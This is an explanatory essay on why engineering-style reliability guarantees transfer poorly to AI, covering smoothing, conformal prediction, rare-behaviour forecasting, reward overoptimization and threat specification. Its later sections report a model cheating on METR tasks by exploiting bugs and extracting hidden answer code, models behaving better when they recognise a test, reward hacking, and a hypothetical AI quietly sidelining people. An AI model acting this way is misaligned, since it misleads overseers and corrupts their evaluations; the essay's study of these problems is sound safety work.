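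Engineers have also tried to build one very reliable system by running several less reliable programs and taking the majority answer. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, independently, two of them will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written programs on a million inputs, the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Developers who use one AI model to check another rely on a similar assumption of independence, and models trained on much the same text may miss the same errors.

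### Can testers fill the gaps between tests?

Engineers can test a beam at a few loads and safely estimate how far it will bend at the loads in between. If it bends by 2 mm under one tonne and 4 mm under two, it should bend by about 3 mm under one and a half. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the computer scientist David Parnas explained why programmers cannot do the same. The paper gave his reasons for resigning that June from a panel advising the US government on software for missile defence.

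Parnas wrote that traditional engineering deals mostly with systems described by continuous functions. In these systems, small changes in the input always cause small changes in the output, so there can be "no hidden surprises" as long as the components stay within their normal operating range. But a program has an enormous number of separate states, and changing one character of its input can make it run instructions that nobody has tested. Successful tests on two inputs are therefore little evidence that the program will work on an input between them.

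Parnas gave older engineering slightly too much credit. The wind's effect on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge varied continuously with wind speed, but a slight increase in speed was enough to turn shrinking swings into growing ones. Parnas limited his claim to the normal operating range, so this case doesn't contradict it, but the bridge's designers did not know where that range ended.

An image network is continuous, which means that small enough changes to a picture change the network's scores only slightly. But continuity doesn't determine how small those changes must be. If each of 50 layers can stretch a difference between two inputs by up to 1.5 times, the only guarantee for the whole network is that it stretches differences by at most about 640 million times. Real networks usually stretch differences far less than such bounds allow, but attackers can often find changes too small for people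 to see that make a network mislabel a picture.

Parnas's argument applies more directly to language models. No sentence is halfway between "delete the file" and "do not delete the file", and a model choosing an action either deletes the file or doesn't.

### Making a network smooth by adding noise

Developers can make an image classifier respond gradually to changes in an image, even if they know nothing about its internal structure. The method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of each image and adds a random amount to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It then runs the classifier on each copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label.

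The main theorem is due to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If the most common label comes up with probability p, and p is more than one half, then no change to the picture smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a bell curve has a fraction p of its area to the left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius R is 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white, or alter 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the scale each.

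The proof works by finding the worst classifier that could exist. Suppose the classifier says "cat" for 99% of the noisy copies of a picture, and an attacker then shifts the picture by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies shifts by d too, and if d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap. To do the attacker the most good, the classifier would have to make its 1% of errors where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. Those errors would fill the region beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even this classifier would say "cat" for a fraction

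Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

of the new copies, where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a fraction. At d = 0.5 the fraction is 91%, and it falls to one half only at d = 1.16. Since no classifier can do worse, the one in use need not be examined. The theorem therefore covers every classifier, as Carnot's bound covers every heat engine. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary would break any stronger promise.

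The program has to estimate p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1% risk of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, the sample would establish only that p was at least 0.99993, by the same reasoning as for clean tests. That limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

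| Radius | Correct, with the answer certified to that radius | Correct without any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues later raised the first certified figure to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove most of the noise before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. The existing theorem still applied, because the two networks together count as a single classifier. Methods that examine the inside of the network had trouble with large networks, and Cohen and colleagues reported that exact ones had not scaled beyond about 100,000 neurons.

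This is a worst-case guarantee, which is rare for large networks, but it ensures only that the answer stays the same within the radius, even if that answer is wrong. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can easily exceed the radius because it changes most of the pixels, although a person would hardly notice. An attacker can also alter a picture to bring it closer to the boundary, so that the program often declines to answer.

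The same idea works for other kinds of change if someone can define their size. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies it to attacks that mislabel training examples, where the size is the number of labels flipped. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far apart two requests are in meaning, so a developer could not state, let alone certify, a radius for rephrased requests.

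### Conformal prediction

Another method, conformal prediction, turns a model's single answer into a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will include the correct one. The set is larger when the model is less reliable. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method from the 1990s.

Suppose a model looks at photographs of skin and gives a probability for each possible diagnosis. A hospital collects nine past cases with known diagnoses and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. In order, the scores are

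0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

The hospital wants the set to include the correct diagnosis at least 80% of the time. With n past cases and an allowed error rate α, it takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is position 8, where the score is 0.70. For each new patient, the set includes every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 50% to a harmless mole, 35% to melanoma and 15% to something else, the doctor sees the first two.

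The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new case is exchangeable with the nine old ones, meaning that every order of the ten cases is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, and in that case it is no higher than the eighth-lowest old score. The proof does not depend on how the model works or how good it is. A useless model would also satisfy the guarantee, but its sets would be too large to help the doctor.

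If the hospital buys a different camera or starts seeing younger patients, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If 5% of them have melanoma, the sets could omit the correct diagnosis for every one of those patients and still reach 80% overall by including it for about 84% of the others.

The hospital could calibrate on melanoma cases separately, but rare harms leave few cases to calibrate on. As with clean testing, stronger guarantees need far more cases: a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 past cases, and a 99.9999% guarantee needs at least 999,999.

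Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted the method to language models in 2024. Their program deletes the least certain claims from a model's answer until everything left is correct with a chosen probability. It can be useful for a biography or a summary of medical research, where someone can check the calibration answers claim by claim. But correct claims can still be dangerous, as in instructions for making a poison.

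### Estimating a hundred-year flood

Tests that find no failures show only that failures are rarer than some limit. To estimate how much rarer, a developer needs to know how close the model came to failing. Hydrologists have long estimated rare floods in a similar way. With perhaps only 50 years of records, they fit a curve to the highest flow in each year and extend it to the flood that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year.

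*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied this kind of statistics to AI. A model's answers are partly random, so a request that it refuses once might succeed on the thousandth attempt. A request's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. Most requests have a very low one, and much of the risk often comes from the few with the highest.

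The method fits a line to the ten test requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, p. The line relates the logarithm of the number of requests to −log(−log p). Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, −log p for the worst request shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.67 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, which is a probability of about 1.7%. A developer who had seen no harmful answers in 1,000 tests could therefore expect some after release.

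Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had a model write 100,000 requests about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

They compared this with a method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the requests, not just the top ten. When forecasting how often a request would exceed a high elicitation probability, the top-ten method was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the bell curve by a factor of thousands. The bell curve also underestimated the worst request 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the top-ten method. A curve that fits ordinary requests well can therefore be badly wrong about the most dangerous ones, as with the loads on steel hangers.

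Unlike smoothing and conformal prediction, this method has no guarantee for a finite sample. In extreme-value theory, the highest values follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, and the ten highest values may be too few to show whether that assumption is right. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, whereas companies receive billions of requests a day. Most of their experiments measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, because this takes much less work than checking whether whole answers would help a criminal.

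The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests and that people do not adapt their requests to the model's answers. A hidden trigger phrase, like the one that made a version of GPT-4o misbehave, would defeat the method even without an adaptive attacker. If no test request contains the phrase, the elicitation probabilities may show no sign of it, just as a century of river levels would not reveal that a dam upstream was about to break.

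### Two models with the same test results

Clean tests, conformal prediction and forecasts each give the same guarantee to any two models that give the same answers in testing. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a basic weakness of testing. It argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and then diverge in new situations. The two four-weight networks described earlier are a small example.

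Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that training may favour the wrong network even if the data single out the right one. Their argument comes from singular learning theory, which applies Bayesian statistics to models such as neural networks. Suppose one solution follows the developers' intentions, while a simpler one takes a shortcut and has a slightly higher loss. After n training examples, the theory prefers the shortcut for as long as

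n / ln n < (difference in complexity) / (difference in loss)

The theory measures complexity with a number called the local learning coefficient. If the shortcut's coefficient is 5 lower and its loss is 0.001 higher, the right-hand side is 5,000, and the shortcut is favored until there are about 54,500 examples.

The formula holds only approximately, for large n, and describes ideal Bayesian inference, which works differently from ordinary training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained on linear regression problems approached the simpler of two solutions first, but there the simpler solution was the one that worked on new data. The calculation shows that a preference for shortcuts is possible, but not how often it produces dangerous models.

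They conclude that developers need to understand how training data shape a network's internal structure. For a system with a fixed job, like the hospital's model, it is easier to keep checking a random sample of new cases, recalibrate when the scores drift, and stop using the model on patients unlike those in its tests. Engineers control conditions in much the same way when they limit the pressure in a boiler. Controlling conditions is much harder for a general-purpose model, because people use it for tasks its developers did not anticipate. It is harder still for an agent, whose actions partly determine its next inputs.

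This objection applies less to smoothing, because the program calculates a new radius for every picture, however unfamiliar. But two networks could still give the same unfamiliar picture different labels, both of them certified.

### Harms that nobody can count

All of these methods need a rule that decides whether an outcome counts as a failure. For chlorine gas, Jones and colleagues could check whether an answer contained the word "bleach". The resulting forecast is about whether that word appears, so it is useful only to the extent that the word indicates real help.

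Many harms people worry about have no rule as good as that. Two careful judges may disagree about whether a model manipulated a user or gave fair advice that the user disliked. A developer could average their ratings and calculate a precise bound, but the bound would apply only to the ratings. A model might learn to please the judges without becoming less manipulative.

Other harms do not appear in any single answer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an AI system that has learned that people make worse decisions than it does, and gradually sidelines them without openly contradicting them. Each of its recommendations might be sensible, so a tester who examined 10,000 of them separately could find no failures. People would still have lost control of the decisions, and nobody has yet proposed a unit for measuring that loss.

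## What changes when the load is chosen by an optimizer or an adversary?

Engineers can estimate the strongest gust in a century and design a bridge for it because wind strikes sound and faulty welds alike. Clean tests and conformal prediction likewise cover only requests from the same source as the tested ones. People who want a model to fail choose their requests differently, and a training process that rewards high scores can also find weaknesses.

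If loads fall at random on the steel hangers described earlier, about 6 hangers in 100,000 fail, so the expected number of failures in a batch of 10,000 is 0.6. Now suppose a saboteur measures every hanger and every load, then puts the heaviest load on the weakest hanger, the second heaviest on the second weakest, and so on. About 32 hangers in the batch fail, although the steel and the loads are the same. The original calculation no longer applies because it assumed that strength and load vary independently.

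### One failure in a billion

Suppose a model fails on one request in a billion. Someone who sends it a million random requests has a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker might instead be able to divide the possible requests in half, find out which half contains the failure, and repeat the process on that half. She would need only about 30 steps, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

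By Landauer's limit, she can learn the 30 bits using only about 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the energy needed to acquire information gives no protection.

The attacker's advantage depends on what she learns from each attempt. A good combination lock gives no clue how close a wrong guess was, so a thief has to try the combinations one by one. An attacker can often learn more from a neural network, because it computes scores that change gradually with the input. A rare failure is hard for an attacker to find only if failed attempts reveal little about where it is.

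### Errors close to every point

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies rare errors in a task simple enough to analyse exactly. A neural network receives a point on one of two spheres, which have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and has to tell which sphere the point is on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions rather than three, because pictures also have many dimensions, one for each pixel.

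They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched the inner sphere for errors, starting from random points on it. On average, the error they found was only 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The best case for the network is that all its errors lie together in a cap around one pole, because any other arrangement would bring them closer to a typical point on average. On the Earth, a cap with a billionth of the surface would have a radius of about 400 metres, and most places would be thousands of kilometres from it. But in 500 dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator. If the sphere has radius 1, the height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. A cap with a billionth of the surface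 begins six standard deviations up, at a height of 0.27, so a typical point is only about 0.27 from the nearest error.

In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where μ is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. For 500 dimensions this gives:

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest average distance to an error |
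|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

Cutting the error rate from one in 100 to one in a million only doubles the distance. The bound holds for every classifier, and the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to it.

The bound does not constrain a network with no errors, and one of the simpler networks had none when given enough training data. In another experiment, a network of that kind started from a perfect solution and was trained further. Its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Training that improves average loss can therefore create the rare failures that an attacker needs.

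The results for real pictures are less discouraging than those for the spheres. For a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the pictures but lay 6.59 away on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. Geometry would allow a much more robust network at that error rate, so something else must contribute to the weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, likewise concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial inputs by itself. By 2018, attackers had already defeated many published defences by adapting to them.

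### Optimizing an imperfect measure

A search for high scores can find weaknesses even if nobody intends harm. To make a language model more helpful, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The reward model only approximates what people want, so this search also finds answers that it overrates.

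Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They could then optimize against a proxy and measure how the gold score changed.

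They measured the pressure of optimization by the KL divergence, which describes how far the model has moved from its starting point:

KL = average of ln [P(new)/P(old)]

P(new) and P(old) are the probabilities that the new and old models give to an answer, and the average is over the new model's answers. If every answer the new model gives is ten times as likely as it was before, KL is ln 10, or about 2.3. With d as the square root of KL, the gain in gold score was close to

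- d(α − βd) when the proxy picked the best of n answers (best-of-n);
- d(α − β ln d) when they trained the model by reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β have to be measured. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the first formula, the gain is largest at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 4 the gain is zero, so an answer chosen from 24 million would be no better on average than one taken at random, although it would get a very high proxy score.

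Gao and colleagues blame the decline mainly on answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, the proxy may also give high scores to answers that are far too long. If the proxy differed from the true score only by ordinary random noise, harder optimization would bring smaller gains than the proxy predicted but would never make the answers worse.

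Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The constants in the laws changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which let the researchers predict the highest gold score for each size.

Later researchers found the same rise and fall elsewhere. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall but don't determine the exact shape of the curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true quality has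 at most one turning point as optimization increases. If these conditions hold, further optimization will not restore quality once it begins to fall.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain can never exceed

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

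Here σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the limit on KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given request. The bound holds no matter how someone uses the data, because nobody can choose well among answers the data do not cover. A developer with 50 relevant comparisons would need about 50 million to double the limit set by the data.

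In the experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gain followed the predicted curve closely, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. The proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve. It explains the ceiling on the gain better than the fall in quality, because the proxy in its mathematical construction is the best estimate the data allow, so optimizing it harder never lowers the expected quality.

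### Is this a stress-strain curve?

These curves somewhat resemble the force curve from a tension test. When a machine stretches a ductile steel bar, the force on the bar rises, peaks and then falls before the bar breaks. Engineers measure that curve on a sample and keep loads well below the peak. A developer could similarly find where quality peaks and stop training before that point.

The first problem is the horizontal axis, KL, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for the same effect. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods, since some changes raise it without affecting quality, and a tiny, well-aimed change could greatly alter behaviour.

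The curve also does not transfer reliably from one model to another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports results for three sizes of one language model family, all trained by the same method. KL grew without immediate collapse in the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights, but similar KL values coincided with severe overoptimization in the model with 2.8 billion. A single KL limit for the family would be hard to trust, as would a single load limit for an alloy if medium-sized beams broke at loads that small and large ones survived.

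The vertical axis is even harder to measure. The testing machine records force directly, but a developer who looks only at the proxy sees a score that keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall, so someone has to measure quality separately. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold model leaves out another gap, the one between people's recorded choices and what they want.

Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback helps. If developers split the training into k rounds and build a new reward model for each, the reinforcement-learning formula implies an extra gain of βd ln k, under simplifying assumptions. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimization but helps less with each repetition.

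The curve is useful for deciding when to stop one kind of training on one kind of model, but it is not a general value like the material properties engineers look up in a handbook. Gao and colleagues also caution that their laws may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which the models they studied were too weak to do.

### When the specimen reacts to the test

METR (2026) ran into a related problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbade. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested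 with the same agent software.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. None of the three ways of handling cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the figures robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

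METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents of it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Engineers do not usually face this difficulty, because a steel beam cannot learn to hide its cracks from tests.

Evaluation awareness makes good results hard to interpret for the same reason. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning that it was in a test. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the awareness and then saw the behaviour change.

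Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves in 10% of all other runs. If it recognises 20% of the tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, testers will measure 1% and may conclude that the model has become much safer, although its behaviour in ordinary use is unchanged.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most capable models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would be unreliable. Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, and Li and colleagues built their benchmark partly to measure how easily models can recognise a given test. But a single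 awareness score may not be enough. Drawing on eight experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured.

### A load that walks

Engineers have also dealt with loads that react to the structure. The Millennium Bridge, a London footbridge, opened on 10 June 2000. According to Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues*, at least 100,000 people came to cross it, up to 2,000 at a time, and the deck swayed sideways so much that many had trouble keeping their balance. Taylor Devices, a maker of dampers, puts the peak sideways acceleration at a quarter of gravity. The operators limited the number of people on the bridge, then closed it two days after it opened.

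People who walk on a swaying deck adjust their steps to stay upright, and in doing so they push the deck in the direction it is already moving. The bridge's engineers, Arup, tested it with crowds and found that each walker in effect removes a little damping. *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* gives the relation:

net damping = original damping × (1 − N/Nc)

where N is the number of walkers on a span and Nc is a critical number. Below Nc, a small sway dies out. Above it, the net damping is negative and the sway grows, as the twisting did at Tacoma. This explains what Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* calls the "on–off" nature of the movement.

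The critical number of walkers was as low as 160. According to Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000), the original damping was only about 1% of critical damping (the amount that just prevents oscillation). With those figures, 80 walkers would halve the damping, and with 240 walkers, a sway of one cycle per second would double about every 22 seconds. A test with 100 people would have given little hint of the danger from a larger crowd.

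Arup decided to raise the damping of the sideways motions to between 15% and 20% of critical. The formula implies that this would raise the critical number of people in the same proportion, to between 2,400 and 3,200, more than the whole bridge held on its opening day. Engineers fitted 91 dampers and the bridge reopened in 2002.

The cure, extra damping, works under both explanations of why the walkers had this effect. Arup at first blamed people walking in step with one another. *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians* later showed that walkers could add to the sway without changing their pace, by shifting where they put their feet to keep their balance.

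This is an encouraging precedent for systems that influence people and are influenced by them. Engineers measured the walkers' reaction, described it with one number per walker and added a margin against it. But unlike an attacker, the walkers were not trying to shake the bridge and did not look for a new way to do so after Arup fitted the dampers.

### Specifying the attacker

Designers of nuclear power plants have to consider people who look for a way in. They cannot defend a plant against every conceivable attack, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a design-basis threat, the attack that a plant's security must defeat. The public rule covers cyberattacks and well-trained attackers who may work in several teams, use vehicle bombs and have help from an insider. The exact number of attackers and their weapons are secret. The rules do not require plant owners to defend against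 an attack by a foreign state. Mock attackers regularly test the guards.

A design-basis threat specifies the attackers a plant must withstand, just as a design load specifies the load a bridge must carry. It replaces the vague claim that the plant is secure with a claim about stated conditions, and it makes clear who is responsible for attacks beyond them. AI developers could similarly specify an attacker's skill, budget, number of attempts and access to the weights, then hire people to attack the system within those limits.

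Three differences would weaken the resulting guarantee. Attackers at a power plant risk their lives and may get only one chance, but someone who attacks a chatbot can fail thousands of times with little risk or expense and share any method that works. Hired testers may also miss a method that a later attacker finds, so their failure does not show that the specified attacker would fail.

The last difference matters most when the model itself might be the attacker. A nuclear plant's walls do not affect how skilled the intruders are. But a more capable model may also be better at getting around the safeguards meant to contain it, so a threat definition written for one model may be too weak for the next.

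### Could a dishonest designer follow the rules?

Critics' more fundamental objection to the bridge comparison is that building codes work because most designers want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could obey every rule and hide the fault in something the rules don't cover. If AI systems eventually design their successors or the software that controls them, people might have to judge designs from a source they cannot trust.

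The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge supports the objection. Someone who secretly understood flutter could have submitted the same drawings on purpose, and a reviewer using the accepted theory would have approved them. Such faults may be very rare in honest engineers' designs, but a dishonest designer searches for them.

Supporters of mathematical proof reply that it can remove the need to trust a designer's motives or competence, because anyone can check a formal proof that the design meets the rules. A proof can also cover every action available to a specified class of attackers, including actions that no tester has thought of.

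Structural engineering already has a modest example in the safe theorem. A checker can verify the forces that a dishonest engineer proposes without trusting her, because the calculation doesn't depend on her motives. But she could violate the theorem's assumptions by choosing a brittle steel or a slender column that buckles, so the checker would have to test the metal and examine the stability independently.

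The reply therefore holds for whatever the proof covers, but an adversary can still attack the rest. For a bridge, the assumptions concern metal, soil and wind, which independent engineers can measure. For an AI system that acts in the world, a proof would need a mathematical definition of harm and a reliable model of the people and machines the system can affect. Even chip designers, who work with ones and zeros and have strong financial reasons to find errors early, have managed to formally verify only small parts of their designs.

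## Should AI developers borrow the methods of high-reliability engineering?

Engineers who build missiles, spacecraft and nuclear plants often have to make something work the first time. They write down exactly what it must do and in what conditions, predict how it will perform, test those predictions, and have other people check the work at each stage. AI researchers disagree about whether these methods, known as high-reliability engineering, could make AI systems safe.

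### Achiam and Byrnes

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough. In 2022 he said he wanted developers to write a specification with "hundreds of pages of documentation" on how a system should behave in each application and how much error is acceptable.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, disagrees. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and Byrnes has in mind an AI that could found and run a company by itself. He worked until 2021 as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. His argument has four steps:

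1. High-reliability engineering needs an exact specification, a known environment, and a model that predicts the performance of the whole from the properties of its parts.
2. Nobody can supply these for an autonomous AGI.
3. Such a system will eventually face situations that no safe test can reproduce, and people may not get a second try.
4. Developers therefore cannot apply the methods yet, although they will need something equivalent before they build AGI.

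A sensor's designer can specify how often it must report a measurement and how much noise is allowed. Byrnes contrasts this with an AI that does what Jeff Bezos did at Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because Bezos and his employees had not invented it yet. Similarly, an AI founder would be valuable because it would do things its owners had not thought of.

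Developers now write specifications of the kind Achiam wanted. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists an updated Model Spec, the company's account of how its models should behave. One reader replied to Byrnes that such documents make up a large part of safety work on current systems and grow as models improve. Byrnes thinks they are a waste of time for AGI. A specification describes what a system should do, but engineers also need good reason to believe the system will do it.

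Recent events partly support his claim about the environment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks and saw failures its tests had missed. The company paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI took this as evidence for releasing systems gradually, and it is probably right about failures of this size.

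Byrnes is more worried about irreversible failures. He imagines people who fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, so they first test one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful. Those tests would be reassuring only if someone had a theory connecting them to the full-sized bomb.

### What engineers understand about the parts

Byrnes lists deep understanding among the things engineers need, meaning models that reliably predict the performance of the whole from the tolerances of its components. A popular version of the bridge comparison holds instead that engineers get firm guarantees without deep understanding.

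A steel rod might be specified as one metre long and 10 mm thick, with a tolerance of 0.1 mm either way in thickness. If the steel yields at no less than 250 MPa, the thinnest permitted rod can carry about 19 kilonewtons. Under a load of 10 kilonewtons, the rod should stretch by 0.62 to 0.65 mm. If it stretches by 0.8 mm in a test, it has passed by holding the load, but the engineers have learned that either the steel or their model of it is wrong. Byrnes says high-reliability engineers design tests to produce many measurements they can compare with predictions, because a mismatch can reveal something they had left out. De Havilland treated the Comet's 18,000 inflations more as a test to pass than as a source of such measurements.

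None of this requires knowledge of atoms, but engineers still understand the structures they build. They know a few measured properties of coupons, joints and wings, and how the properties at one level determine those at the next.

Neural networks lack these intermediate levels. Nobody can state the tolerance of a layer and calculate from it how often a model will delete the wrong file. Interpretability researchers may eventually identify parts whose tolerances would allow such a calculation.

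### Asking for less

Several readers of Byrnes's post suggested that developers could set the easier goal of specifying only what an AI must never do. One pointed out that laws already do this for people. Another recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, whose experiment with John Knight showed separately written programs failing together. In that reader's example, engineers decide that lightning must never strike a device, then design the system so the device is never outdoors in a thunderstorm.

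Byrnes answers that a capable agent would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions it obeyed to the letter. If the agent obeyed the spirit of the list, a single rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages of prohibitions. Nobody knows how to build either kind of agent reliably.

This answer is strong against rules that the AI must interpret, but weaker against rules that other equipment enforces. A computer with no network connection cannot send an email, however its software interprets the rules. Another reader proposed controls of this kind, including limits on electricity and computing power, and a switch that cuts power to a data centre. Engineers could certify such a switch by ordinary methods. The switch would help only if people noticed the danger in time and no copy of the AI was running elsewhere.

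Developers might also certify models for narrow tasks, for example by showing that a model resists certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to certifying a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h. He accepts that developers can make language models very reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but points out that nobody has made one that users cannot trick into breaking its rules.

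The reply works better for products that stay narrow. An AI that only writes mathematical proofs could speed up research with little direct effect on anything else, and other people or programs could check its work. But companies have a strong financial incentive to build general-purpose AI.

A third suggestion was to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. A data centre would run many copies of an AI, so if 99.9% of them behaved well, they could police the rest. This depends on the copies failing independently.

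### Two barriers with a shared cause

Suppose a developer puts two barriers between a model and some harm, and each fails 1% of the time. In general,

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If the failures are independent, the last term is still 1%, so both barriers fail once in 10,000 cases.

Now suppose that 0.5% of cases share a cause that defeats both barriers, such as a type of request that neither barrier's designers considered. Each barrier still fails in 1% of cases overall, because it also fails separately in about another 0.5%. The two then fail together in about 0.5% of cases, 50 times as often as before. Tests of each barrier alone would give the same results in both situations.

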